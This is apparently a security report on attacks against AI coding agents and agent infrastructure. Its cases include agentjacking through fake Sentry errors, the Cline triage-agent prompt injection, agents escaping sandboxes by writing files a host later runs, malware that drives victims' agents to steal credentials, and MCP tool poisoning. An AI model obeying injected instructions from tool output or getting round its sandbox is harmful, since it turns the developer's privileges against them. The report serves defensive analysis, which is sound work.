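Agents tend to trust what their tools return, even when a tool is passing on text from strangers. Sentry, a popular service that collects error reports from running software, gives each customer a key that can only be used to send reports. The key is public because visitors' browsers need it to report a website's crashes. Tenet Security used such keys to submit false errors containing text that looked like Sentry's advice on how to fix them. When a developer asked a coding agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent fetched the false report and ran the command it recommended, with all the developer's privileges.

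Tenet calls this agentjacking. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports that the attack worked 85% of the time across agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and that Tenet confirmed it against more than 100 real targets. The agents ran the command even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data. Tenet also counted 2,388 organisations with keys that an attacker could use to submit a false error. To be hijacked, an organisation would also need a coding agent that reads its Sentry reports and can run commands.

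The Sentry case is the closest of these disclosures to cluster management, because an agent that maintains training jobs also works from error messages. An outsider usually can't write to a private cluster's logs directly, but might get a line into them through a file that the cluster processes.

An early example from 2025 is CurXecute, a flaw that Aim Labs, a security research group, found in the coding tool Cursor. An attacker could post a hostile message where Cursor would read it, such as a public Slack channel. If a user then asked Cursor to summarise the messages, the agent could add an entry to its own list of MCP servers, and Cursor started whatever was on that list without asking for approval. Version 1.3 stopped that edit from launching a program, but the agent still had to read messages that outsiders could write.

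Mozilla's bug-hunting programme 0DIN used a clean-looking repository to expose Claude Code to prompt injection and to attackers who could take remote control of the machine, according to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026). Scanning a repository before an agent opens it may therefore find nothing suspicious, even if the repository is dangerous.

### Why agent frameworks are attractive targets

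An agent framework is software that connects models, tools, memory and several agents into one workflow. Each service in the workflow needs a credential, and because no person is there to type it in, the framework has to store all the credentials where its own program can read them. A server that runs a framework may therefore hold the keys to a model provider, several databases, a code host and a cloud account. The server is also designed to run code, since users add their own components and agents write scripts. In most web applications an attacker has to work hard to make the server run a command, but a framework has this ability built in, so a small mistake in access control can let an attacker use it.

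Langflow, an open-source tool for building agent workflows on a visual canvas, had a feature that checked whether a piece of code was valid. The check ran some of the code and didn't require a login, so anyone who could reach the server over the network could run commands on it. The flaw, CVE-2025-3248, has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, and version 1.3.0 fixed it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of vulnerabilities under active exploitation in May 2025, and criminals used it to add servers to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

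LangChain, a widely used library for building agents, saves objects as text and restores them later, using a special label to recognise its own objects. It failed to neutralise that label in data from outside, so such data could be restored as a trusted object and, in some configurations, reveal secrets from the server's settings. A model's output could carry the label, so a prompt injection might start the attack. The security company Cyata disclosed the flaw, CVE-2025-68664, in December 2025, when LangChain released a fix. In its disclosure, Cyata didn't report any attacks that had used the flaw.

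Checkmarx's *AI fights and more attacks on dev infrastructure* (2026) reports that the command-running tool in another framework, ModelScope's MS-Agent, didn't properly sanitize its input, so an attacker could run commands on the host (CVE-2026-2256).

Ray is probably the most relevant case for a frontier project, although it isn't strictly an agent framework. It is open-source software that spreads training and other AI work across a cluster. Its job interface accepts work from anyone who can reach it, because its developer, Anyscale, designed it for use inside a trusted network. Researchers reported this as a flaw, CVE-2023-48022, but Anyscale disputed that it was one. Some users left the interface open to the internet. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been exploiting such clusters for about seven months, stealing credentials and mining cryptocurrency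 on the machines. A second campaign followed in 2025.

A hijacked agent inside the network could reach the cluster's job interface even if the project kept that interface off the public internet, as a frontier project presumably would. A private framework would protect a project from criminals who scan the internet for known products, but it would still keep many keys in one place, and fewer outside researchers would look for its flaws.

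### What a sandbox shares with its host

A sandbox is a restricted environment meant to keep code or an agent from reaching other systems. How well it does this depends largely on what it shares with the host, the machine it runs on. The most important shared part is often the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls every program's access to memory, files and devices.

| Type of sandbox | What it has of its own | What it shares with the host |
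|---|---|---|
| Process limits | A set of rules about which files and network addresses the program may use | The kernel, the user's account and most files, apart from what the rules forbid |
| Container | Its own view of files, running programs and network | The kernel, plus any folders or services that someone connects to it |
| Small virtual machine | Its own kernel and a simulated computer | The physical hardware, the software that runs virtual machines, and any connected folders |

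Process limits start quickly and let an agent work in a developer's folders, so coding agents on laptops often use them. Containers are common in build pipelines and clusters. A flaw in the host's kernel can let code escape from either. Escaping a small virtual machine is considerably harder because code usually has to break the machine's own kernel and then the much smaller layer beneath it, but the machine uses more memory.

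AI training weakens container isolation because the code needs graphics processors (GPUs), and a container can't use the host's GPUs without outside software. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit is software of this kind. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in it, CVE-2025-23266, with a severity of 9.0. A helper program that ran on the host with full privileges accepted a setting from the container it was preparing, so a malicious container could make the helper load the attacker's code, giving the attacker control of the host and everything else running on it. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8. On a shared cluster that hadn't been updated, an agent that could choose which container to launch might have used the flaw to reach other people's training jobs.

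Pillar Security's *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) describes how agents escaped the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent could escape without breaking the sandbox, just by writing something inside it that a trusted program outside would later run, load or treat as safe.

The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* lists the four kinds of mistake to which Pillar traces its seven findings. One is relying on a list of forbidden actions, which can't cover everything an operating system can do. Another is treating settings files in the agent's folder as plain data when the host will run commands from them. Cursor had this problem and fixed it in version 3.0.0.

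Codex treated a command as safe because of its name, even though the command's options could make it change files. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.95.0, according to Techzine. The remaining kind of mistake is leaving a powerful service within the agent's reach. Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI could all connect to a Docker service, which manages containers and had enough privileges to run code on the host. Attackers can no longer exploit this flaw in any of the three.

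Google accepted two findings about Antigravity as valid but considered them hard to exploit, lowered their severity and did not patch them. In its advice on Plugin4Shell, Google has been directing Gemini CLI users to Antigravity, so those who switch are exposed to these two flaws.

A stronger sandbox wouldn't have prevented all of this. If a virtual machine shares a folder with its host and the host runs what it finds there, code the agent puts in that folder runs outside the sandbox. An AI project can't entirely avoid this, because its agents write code, settings and datasets for other systems to use. Isolation protects the machine while the agent works, but whatever leaves the sandbox needs its own check, preferably by something that doesn't assume the sandbox has made it safe.

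### Flaws that a patch can close

Some of these flaws are ordinary bugs that programmers know how to fix. If an agent installs a different version of a plugin from the one it was supposed to install, one more check fixes the problem. Langflow's missing login and the flaw in the helper in NVIDIA's toolkit are also ordinary bugs. Such bugs mostly endanger organisations that haven't yet installed the update, or that use software like Gemini CLI that will never get one.

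Comment and Control is harder to fix, because each part of the system did what its maker intended. The reviewer read a pull request, ran some commands and posted its findings. Guan argues that the injected text "is not a bug; it is context that the agent is designed to process". Agentjacking also relies on intended behavior, since Sentry accepts errors from the public and the agent is designed to act on them. The AI Now Institute reports similar exposure in agents that people use to check outside code for security problems.

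Vendors can still make such attacks harder, but Meged doubts that paying for one bug at a time is the right approach. He told Help Net Security that a payment suggests the matter is closed, when the same researcher keeps getting through the same weak point in different ways. He wants the software to check again whether something is safe at the moment it is used. For example, a command that only reads a file stops being harmless when the next step posts the output in public, as does an approved web address when a stranger writes the page behind it. OpenAI's separation of its two Codex stages is a structural fix of this kind, and Google's change to its trust model more or less is too.

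Vendors don't agree on which problems count as flaws. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, compares their replies to reports of binary planting, in which an attacker leaves a program where a tool will run it by mistake. GitHub accepted the report on Copilot's command-line tool, paid a bounty and then reduced its severity rating to low. OpenAI closed the report on Codex as "Not Applicable". Google acknowledged the problem in Gemini CLI without saying when it would fix it. Amazon rated the problem in its Kiro tool 8.8 out of 10 and fixed it promptly. Differences between the products may justify some of this variation, but a customer who relied on the vendors' responses would get four different impressions of one class of flaw.

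Approval prompts raise a similar disagreement. Wiz found that Claude Code could ask permission to edit a harmless-looking settings file when the edit would change a different file that controls who can log in to the computer. A vendor can say that the user agreed to the edit, but Hyrax answers that consent requires accurate information, which seems right. Anthropic said it had already added a warning for this in February 2026, before Wiz's report, and current versions also warn before they write to sensitive files.

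When a weakness follows from the agent's purpose, the remaining option is to give the agent less power. How much this hinders the work depends on the job. An agent that sorts incoming problem reports needs only to read and label them, so it can work almost as well without a command line or a publishing key. For an agent that repairs a training cluster, a project could split the reading and the repairing between two agents, or have a person approve each repair, but either would lose some of the speed that was the reason for using an agent.

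## Recorded attacks on AI coding tools since 2025

Since July 2025, attackers have tampered with several AI coding tools and used some victims' own agents against them. These attacks targeted real users, unlike the demonstrations in the previous section. Nearly all were supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker tampers with software that the victim gets from someone else. In most, the attacker got in by ordinary means, such as a misused access token, and AI agents played a part only later or not at all. The main exception is Cline, where a stranger could use text to take over an agent in the build pipeline.

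### Malware that uses the victim's agent

In July 2025 an intruder put a destructive prompt into the Amazon Q extension for Microsoft's VS Code editor. Amazon Q is Amazon's coding assistant. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the project's build settings contained a GitHub token with wider permissions than it should have had. The intruder used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

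JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) describes how the new code was written to start Amazon's command-line agent on the developer's computer and ask it to wipe the machine and the user's cloud resources. The code contained no deletion commands of its own, so any damage would depend on whether the agent complied. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running, and it reported no harm to customers.

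The change entered the repository on 13 July and went out to users on 17 July. Nobody caught it until researchers raised the alarm on 23 July, according to Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands*. The attacker told the news site 404 Media that they got administrative permissions simply by submitting a pull request from a new account. But CyberInsider reports that a researcher who searched GitHub's event logs found no trace of that request. AWS gives a more specific explanation, but doesn't say in its bulletin how the intruder obtained the token.

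The next month, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript software. These versions stayed available for about five hours. The attackers had stolen Nx's key for publishing on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, through a flaw in the project's build pipeline. The pipeline pasted pull request titles into a command without sanitizing them, so anyone who put a command in a title could run it in the pipeline.

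The malware started Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q on a victim's machine with the usual permission checks switched off and used them to look for secrets, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026). It also collected some common kinds of token with ordinary code, then posted what it had found in public repositories under the victims' own GitHub accounts.

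Attackers later used a similar method in an editor extension for Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security. VPNCentral's *Aqua Trivy Extension Hit by AI-Powered Supply Chain Attack*, which relays findings from the security company Socket, describes two tampered versions. One used a prompt of about 2,000 words to make the victim's agents search for credentials, financial data and messages, then send them by email or a messaging service. The other had the agent write system details and tokens to a file and upload it to GitHub. If the machine had no AI tools, the attack failed silently.

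In these three cases the attacker could already run code on the victim's machine, so an agent wasn't strictly necessary. Malware running under a developer's account can use the developer's credentials directly. The agent mainly helps by searching an unfamiliar machine for anything that looks valuable, while ordinary malware carries a list of places to look. The attacker's instructions to the agent are also in plain English, which doesn't match the signatures that malware scanners search for.

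### An email tool that copied the mail

A malicious MCP server can do harm without getting the agent to misbehave. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported on postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through Postmark. Someone unconnected with Postmark had published it as a copy of the company's own MCP server. The early versions worked as advertised, and people were already relying on the package when a later version began sending a hidden copy of every message to an outside address.

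The agent asked a tool to send an email, the tool sent it, and the agent had no sign that a second copy had gone elsewhere. This attack stole emails, but a server that reports experiment results or submits training jobs could similarly alter them in transit. A project that tested such a server only when first installing it would have found nothing wrong.

### How a stranger's text could reach Cline's publishing keys

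Cline, an open-source coding tool, has more than five million installations. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers set up a separate agent, based on Claude Code, to sort problem reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, its title went directly into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands.

The maintainers had let the triage agent read the code but not change it, and had given it no publishing keys. However, its job shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test version. GitHub's build service uses this cache to store downloaded files so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. A hijacked triage agent could therefore leave altered files in the cache for the publishing job to load. That job held keys that could publish both nightly and regular releases of Cline to npm and two marketplaces for editor extensions.

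The security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan) discovered all this in late December. He tested the prompt injection on a copy of the repository, and the agent obeyed the malicious title in every attempt, even though it ran Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in Gray Swan's public contest. Khan's title looked like a routine technical message, and the agent had the tools to act on it.

Khan did not test the attack on Cline's own repository, as he emphasised in a later statement excerpted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. His demonstration therefore shows that an outsider could have hijacked the agent, but it isn't evidence that anyone did.

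He reported the vulnerability to Cline on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He tried to reach the company three more times and received only a ticket number. On 9 February he published his findings, and Cline removed the triage agent within 30 minutes.

Someone else may already have gained access. Between 31 January and 3 February, several of the nightly publishing jobs failed in a way characteristic of Cacheract, a public tool Khan had written to demonstrate attacks on caches. Khan considers the triage agent the most obvious way in but says the actual route is unclear. The intruder could have been another researcher.

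### What the later attacker did

On 10 February an anonymous person wrote to Khan, claiming to have working Cline keys for npm and the extension marketplace Open VSX. Khan forwarded the claim to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every old key and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases.

Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) explains that staff had deleted the wrong npm key, so an old, exposed key still worked. They checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active keys but didn't list the exposed one. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, an unknown person used the exposed key to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program.

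The attacker left the program unchanged from the previous version and added only an instruction to install OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant, alongside it. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm, flagged the release after 14 minutes. Cline's earlier releases came with a cryptographic record of how its build pipeline had produced them, but this one didn't. The compromised release remained available for seven hours and 56 minutes, until Cline published a clean version.

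People and automated systems downloaded the tampered version about 4,000 times, so the figure doesn't measure the number of victims. It is also close to Cline's normal traffic. A Socket report excerpted by the AI Incident Database put Cline's usual downloads at around 90,000 a week, which works out to about 4,300 in eight hours. However, Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

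How much harm this caused is disputed. Rizwan describes OpenClaw as a legitimate project that posed no security risk. Likhith considers installing it secretly dangerous, because it has broad access to the machine and can run permanently in the background. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs rated the impact as low because the tampered release didn't start the background service through which OpenClaw receives commands. Plate's point seems decisive for the February attack. But as the researcher Yuval Zacharia pointed out, an attacker who had started the service and could send it prompts would have had a capable agent on each machine and no need for conventional malware.

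Cline's post-mortem matches Khan's account of how the vulnerability worked, the ignored reports and the mistake with the key. It doesn't mention the anonymous warning, which had given the company a week to check again. It explains how an attacker could have used the triage agent to obtain the npm key, but presents no logs showing that anyone did. The AI Incident Database writes that someone "reportedly exploited" the agent, and Khan presumes that the publisher of version 2.3.0 used the flaw he found. The Hacker News reports this as fact. The triage agent is by far the most likely route, but the public evidence falls slightly short of proving that the attacker used prompt injection.

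Rizwan concludes that letting a model run commands while it reads strangers' text in a build pipeline is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Cline has removed its triage agents and stopped using the cache in publishing jobs. It has also replaced its permanent npm key with a method that ties each release to a particular run of the build pipeline. When staff revoke a key, they now test it to confirm that it no longer works instead of relying on a dashboard.

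A frontier AI project could make the same mistake even if it is careful about permissions. Cline's maintainers kept the publishing keys away from the triage agent but overlooked the files it shared with a more privileged job. Research clusters have a lot of shared storage, including dataset caches, saved software environments and folders of intermediate results, and people may not think of write access to a cache as sensitive.

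### A tampered Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, the extension marketplace of the coding tool Cursor offered a maliciously altered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. It was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time and affected up to 5,000 users, according to Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026). Cursor's notice lists two malicious versions, 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026).

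The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, even if the user never opened Claude Code or approved anything. It tried to give the attacker permanent access to the machine through SSH, a standard system for remote login. It also sent the attacker the user's name, network address and other details. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* adds that these included the names of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or cloud keys. The values stayed on the machine, but the attacker could use the names to decide which machines were worth returning to.

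Remote login would have failed on most Macs and Windows machines, because turning on SSH requires administrator rights that the extension usually lacked. On Macs, the malware also often skipped that step because of a faulty check. The malware still left scripts that kept running after the user uninstalled the extension. Cursor had the attacker's server taken offline and advised affected users to replace every credential their machines could reach.

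Cursor hasn't disclosed how the intruder got into its marketplace, according to Punto Informatico's *Estensione Claude Code di Cursor installa backdoor SSH*. Anthropic said that its own systems and its employees' laptops were not compromised, and Microsoft found no malicious copies on npm or in its own marketplace. The security company Phorion, which discovered the altered extension, said it came from Open VSX, which other editors also use. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputes that Open VSX was affected and says the extension was only in Cursor's marketplace.

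As far as the published analyses show, no agent took part in the attack. The attacker hid ordinary code in a popular product, a method that would have worked just as well with software unrelated to AI. But developers who use coding agents often have valuable credentials on their machines, which makes an extension like this a good target. Sharma also points out that agents and automatic updates increasingly install such software, so there may be no person to notice anything odd. In this case, even someone who checked the publisher's name would have found it correct.

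### Attacks that needed no agent

Attackers can reach AI companies through ordinary software without hijacking an agent. On 19 March 2026, a group called TeamPCP used one of Aqua Security's automated accounts to publish a malicious version of the Trivy vulnerability scanner that stole credentials. Many projects run Trivy in their build pipelines, where credentials are often accessible.

Five days later the group published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that gives software one interface to many companies' AI models. Both versions also stole credentials, and the second ran every time any Python program started on the machine, even one that didn't use LiteLLM.

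The link between the two attacks is plausible but unproven. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* calls it a "working hypothesis" that the group got in through Trivy. One of LiteLLM's automated test jobs installed Trivy and could access more than 230 secrets, including keys for the model providers that LiteLLM supports. But in the logs that Boost examined, that job had installed a clean version of Trivy. A LiteLLM maintainer publicly blamed Trivy, but cited outside research, including Boost's.

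The attackers also controlled a maintainer's GitHub account. They used it to close a public warning about the malware 61 minutes after a researcher posted it, and then to make 70 private repositories public in just over three minutes. Several of those repositories concerned customers' live systems. Mercor, a company that hires experts to produce training data for AI laboratories, later said it was one of thousands of companies affected through LiteLLM. A supplier like Mercor may know a lot about what its customers are training their models to do, and anyone able to alter its data might influence those models.

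Similar attacks reached OpenAI twice that spring. On 31 March the automated workflow that signs OpenAI's Mac applications downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a popular JavaScript library. The workflow had access to the signing certificate, which lets a computer verify that an application comes from OpenAI. *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes that the malware probably didn't get the certificate, because of the timing of the steps in the job. OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway.

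OpenAI traced the incident to a misconfigured workflow. The workflow identified a component by a label that could later point to different code. It also set no minimum age for new packages, a control that gives other people time to discover malware before installation. OpenAI then accelerated the rollout of this control and of software that checks where packages come from.

The rollout was still incomplete about six weeks later, when malware hidden in TanStack, another collection of JavaScript libraries, reached two employees' devices. Neither device had the new settings, which would have prevented the download, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The malware took a limited set of credentials from internal code repositories that the two employees could access. Those repositories also contained signing certificates for several OpenAI products,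 so the company replaced the certificates. It found no evidence that the attacker had used the stolen credentials or altered any software.

OpenAI doesn't specify whether a person, a script or a coding agent installed the malicious package. The malware would have worked in any of these cases. The incident is a useful baseline for judging the risk that agents add, because OpenAI already had a weakness in ordinary software installation. It knew the fix but hadn't finished applying it when the next attack came.

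Waiting periods would also have helped in some of the other cases. Likhith reports that most attacks of this kind come to light within 24 hours, and StepSecurity's product, which the company has an interest in promoting, waits two days by default. A two-day wait would have kept out the tampered Cline release, and the same rule for editor extensions would have blocked the fake Claude Code update. It would not have stopped the Amazon Q release, which nobody detected for six days. A package written to do harm only inside one laboratory could behave normally everywhere else and go undetected through any reasonable wait.

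### Whether the attacks needed an agent

The table shows whether each attack would have worked without an AI agent. It lists "partial" where the attacker used an agent for only one stage.

| Case | What the agent did | Would it have worked without an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | Would have carried out the deletion | Partly. The intruder got code into the release without an agent, but this code needed one to delete anything |
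| Nx, August 2025 | Searched victims' files for secrets | Mostly. The way in and some of the theft used ordinary code |
| Malicious email MCP server, September 2025 | Sent email through the server | No, because agents are what use MCP servers. A tampered email library could do the same to ordinary software |
| Trivy editor extension | Searched for credentials and sent them out | No. The attack did nothing on machines without AI tools, though the attacker could have used ordinary malware |
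| Cline, December 2025 to February 2026 | Probably gave the attacker a way into the build pipeline | Probably not by this route. Anyone with the stolen key could publish the tampered release without an agent |
| Trivy, LiteLLM and Mercor, March 2026 | No known part | Yes |
| Axios at OpenAI, March 2026 | No known part | Yes |
| TanStack at OpenAI, May 2026 | No known part | Yes |
| Claude Code extension, October 2026 | None. The extension was a disguise for ordinary malware | Yes |

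Cline is the only case here in which an agent probably gave an outsider access, but the general problem is older than AI agents. Snyk compares the Cline case with a December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a maker of image-recognition software, in which attackers used a badly configured build pipeline to publish malicious packages.

Nx is an even closer comparison to Cline, because both projects put a stranger's text (a pull request title at Nx, an issue title at Cline) where it could act as a command. Nx could fix this the way programmers fix SQL injection, by making its software treat the title only as data. Cline had no equally reliable fix for a language model, and it removed the agent.

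Nine cases are too few to estimate how common such attacks are, and they aren't a random sample. Attacks involving AI agents may be over-represented because they attract more attention than ordinary password thefts.

This record almost certainly omits quiet attacks. Security companies monitor public registries, TeamPCP announced its plans on the messaging service Telegram, and Khan could see signs of an earlier intruder at Cline because the project's build logs were public. Outsiders can't inspect a frontier AI project's internal pipelines. If a hostile document caused a research agent to discard useful training data, nothing would appear on a public registry.

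Victims may also keep quiet about attacks they do find. According to CyberInsider, Amazon did not publicly acknowledge the tampered Q extension until 404 Media had reported on it. OpenAI had to ask Mac users to update their applications after both of its incidents, so it could not easily have kept them secret. A laboratory that discovered sabotage in a training run could more easily do so, because its customers would not need to do anything, and a national project might have orders not to disclose it.

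## Surveys of the credentials and tools given to agents

The harm a hijacked agent can do depends on what its credentials give access to and how long they stay valid. A coding agent on a developer's laptop usually runs under the developer's account. Whoever hijacks it can then reach what the developer can reach until the session ends, and the logs will record the attacker's actions under the developer's name.

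An agent on a cluster or in a build pipeline is more likely to have a non-human identity, which is an account or credential that belongs to a program or agent rather than a person. A project can give this account fewer permissions than any employee has and can see in the logs what the agent did. The key is often the weak point, because many of these accounts use a fixed key that works until someone revokes it, and employees are unlikely to notice when a stranger uses it.

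A short-lived token for a single task is safer. The agent proves its identity to a central service, which issues a token that allows only what the task needs and expires within minutes or hours. Someone who copies the token can use it only until it expires. Expiry protects less if an attacker has hijacked the agent itself, because the agent can keep asking for new tokens as long as it seems to be doing its job.

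### One shared key or ten short-lived ones

Suppose ten jobs on a cluster use the same permanent key, an attacker copies it, and staff take 30 days to notice. The attacker has access to ten jobs for 720 hours, or 7,200 job-hours. If each job has its own key, replaced every hour, one copied key gives the attacker at most one job-hour of access.

If the attacker hijacks one of the ten agents instead, that agent will keep receiving a new key every hour, so the attacker gets 720 job-hours. This is a tenth of the 7,200 that the shared key would have given, and the reduction comes entirely from keeping the jobs separate. An attacker who takes over the service that issues the keys gets all 7,200 job-hours, so that service needs better protection than any of the jobs.

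Job-hours are a poor measure of destruction, since an agent could delete a saved model in a minute. Separate keys still limit the damage, because an attacker can reach only one job's files instead of all ten jobs' files. They also make it easier to respond to a leak. Revoking a shared key stops all ten jobs, which gives staff a reason to delay, and the logs may not show which job leaked it. Frontier projects have also used shared keys, and one for software packages was involved in OpenAI's July 2026 incident.

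### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift, owned by the software company Salesloft, is a sales chatbot with AI features. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept records about their own clients. For each connection, Drift held tokens under OAuth, a standard that lets one service act inside another without knowing the customer's password.

In August 2025 an attacker used tokens stolen from Salesloft's Drift chatbot to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of more than 700 organisations, according to Google's threat researchers. Salesloft's investigation found that an intruder had got into its GitHub account months earlier, and later into Drift's cloud systems, where the tokens were stored. Because the tokens were valid and belonged to an application approved to access Salesforce, the attacker didn't need to hijack the chatbot or break into any customer's network.

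The copying lasted about ten days, until Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every Drift token on 20 August. The attacker also searched the stolen records for more credentials. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its access tokens in the data and replaced them all.

Services that host tools for agents can also gather many customers' keys in one place. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) describes a bug that the company's researchers found in Smithery.ai, a popular registry that also hosts MCP servers. The bug exposed a token with far too many permissions, which an attacker could have used to run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and read the keys of thousands of customers. GitGuardian doesn't report that anyone exploited the bug.

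### Keys that leak and keep working

GitGuardian sells software that finds leaked credentials, and each year it scans the public code on GitHub for them. In 2025 it found 28.65 million new ones, 34% more than in 2024. But the number of public commits (saved changes to code) grew by about 43%, so leaks per commit fell slightly. GitGuardian also added 105 detectors during the year, which alone would have raised the count.

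In 2025, 3.2% of commits that named Claude Code as a co-author leaked a credential, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The agent may not have caused the extra leaks, since its users may have been less experienced or working on different kinds of software. By December, Claude Code's commits leaked credentials at about the same rate as commits by people alone.

The scan found 24,008 credentials in configuration files for MCP servers, and GitGuardian confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. Some official setup guides for these servers tell users to put the key directly in the file.

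What happens after a leak is probably more important. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. Some teams don't replace leaked keys because doing so can break every system that uses them. Teams that do act can still make mistakes, as Cline did when it deleted the wrong npm key.

GitGuardian also analysed credentials that a malicious npm campaign, Shai-Hulud 2, had collected from 6,943 machines, 59% of them in build pipelines. The data contained 33,185 different credentials, at least 3,760 of which were still valid. Each valid one appeared in about eight places on the same machine. The machines aren't a random sample, because all of them had installed a malicious package, but the data come from real files rather than questionnaires.

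An agent that can read files on a machine where credentials are stored, or search a company's private code, has more authority than anyone decided to give it, because it can use the credentials it finds. GitGuardian found at least one credential in 32.2% of internal code repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. It suggests that developers are less careful with code they expect only colleagues to see.

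### Counting identities

The most quoted figure on non-human identities comes from Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), a survey of 2,930 cybersecurity decision-makers. Respondents reported an average of 109 machine identities for every human one, including 79 AI agents. At that ratio, a firm with 1,000 employees would have 79,000 agent identities, which seems high for an ordinary company. Palo Alto Networks sells identity security, but it also has first-hand experience of the problem as a victim of the Drift theft.

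Other surveys also found that the numbers are large and growing, but their results have little else in common. In a survey by ManageEngine, another vendor, nearly half of organisations reported more than 100 machine identities per human, and some sectors reported 500, according to Help Net Security's *Identity security planning for 2026 is shifting under pressure*. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveyed over 500 professionals and found that 76% of organisations had seen growth in non-human identities and 74% used agents or automations that need credentials. The headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* presents the 76% as the size of the increase rather than the share of organisations that saw one.

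The ratio is also a poor measure of risk. A project that replaced its one shared key with ten separate ones would be safer but would report ten times as many identities.

The share of agents with more access than they use would be a better guide, but none of these surveys measured it, and no official or academic count appears to exist. Measuring it would require comparing the permissions each agent holds with the ones it has used, and only the organisation or its security vendor can see both.

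A Palo Alto Networks survey provides some indirect evidence. Respondents said that on average 40% of their AI agents could access organisational data, such as financial records or intellectual property. Only 39% of privileged access was granted just when needed or left no standing permissions behind. 56% of organisations said they couldn't effectively limit service accounts, a common kind of non-human identity, to the minimum access at all times. In the survey's most striking finding on excess access, 96% of respondents said that people in their organisation had far more access than their roles required, a figure that is easy to mistake for one about agents.

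Respondents may also be too confident. Although 91% believed they could quickly contain a compromised agent, only 41% had incident response procedures that included revoking tokens, keys or certificates.

### Scans of the tools

Between July and October 2026, the vendor Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components from npm, its Python equivalent PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22% of flagged MCP servers contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, in which a tool itself carries hostile instructions for the agent. It also reports that 16% contained code that runs as soon as someone installs or loads the component.

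The 22% is a share of the servers that Ox had already flagged as suspicious, not of all MCP servers, and the magazine doesn't say how many Ox flagged. If Ox flagged 1% of servers, about 0.2% of all servers would contain such instructions, and if it flagged 20%, 4.4% would. Still, the figure shows that a scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss part of the problem. This applies even more to skills. Of the flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, 44% told the agent to send data out, and none ran code on installation.

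Ox also reports that 82% were malicious from the first version it saw. Comparing a new version with an older, clean one would have exposed the malicious Postmark server but wouldn't help with most of these. 67% of the servers ran on the publisher's own machines, where a customer can't check which code is running.

Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub, a marketplace for the assistant OpenClaw, and found critical security issues in 534 of them (13%). Reviewers confirmed that 76 skills (about 1.9%) were malicious. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), the technical report, says that the 76 came from a historical copy of the marketplace, so the percentage is approximate. ClawHub is open to the public, so a frontier project's own collection should have a much lower share of flawed or malicious skills.

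A tool can also be dangerous without being malicious. Noma Security, another vendor, checked hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills for risky abilities. About one in four of the servers could let an agent run arbitrary code, according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution risk* (2026). The most common risky ability was changing data or settings, which is the ability a saboteur needs. Noma found that investigators can match a server's actions to the agent's requests, but can only guess which line of a skill led to an action.

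*Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) explains that an agent's software merges the tool descriptions from every connected server into one list and sends it to the model with the user's request. The model therefore receives a malicious server's description alongside those of trusted tools, even if the task is unrelated to that server.

### What the 2026 guidance recommends

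The fullest official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with CISA, the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It illustrates the risks with invented scenarios and contains no counts of its own. In one, an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a purchasing agent and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every change.

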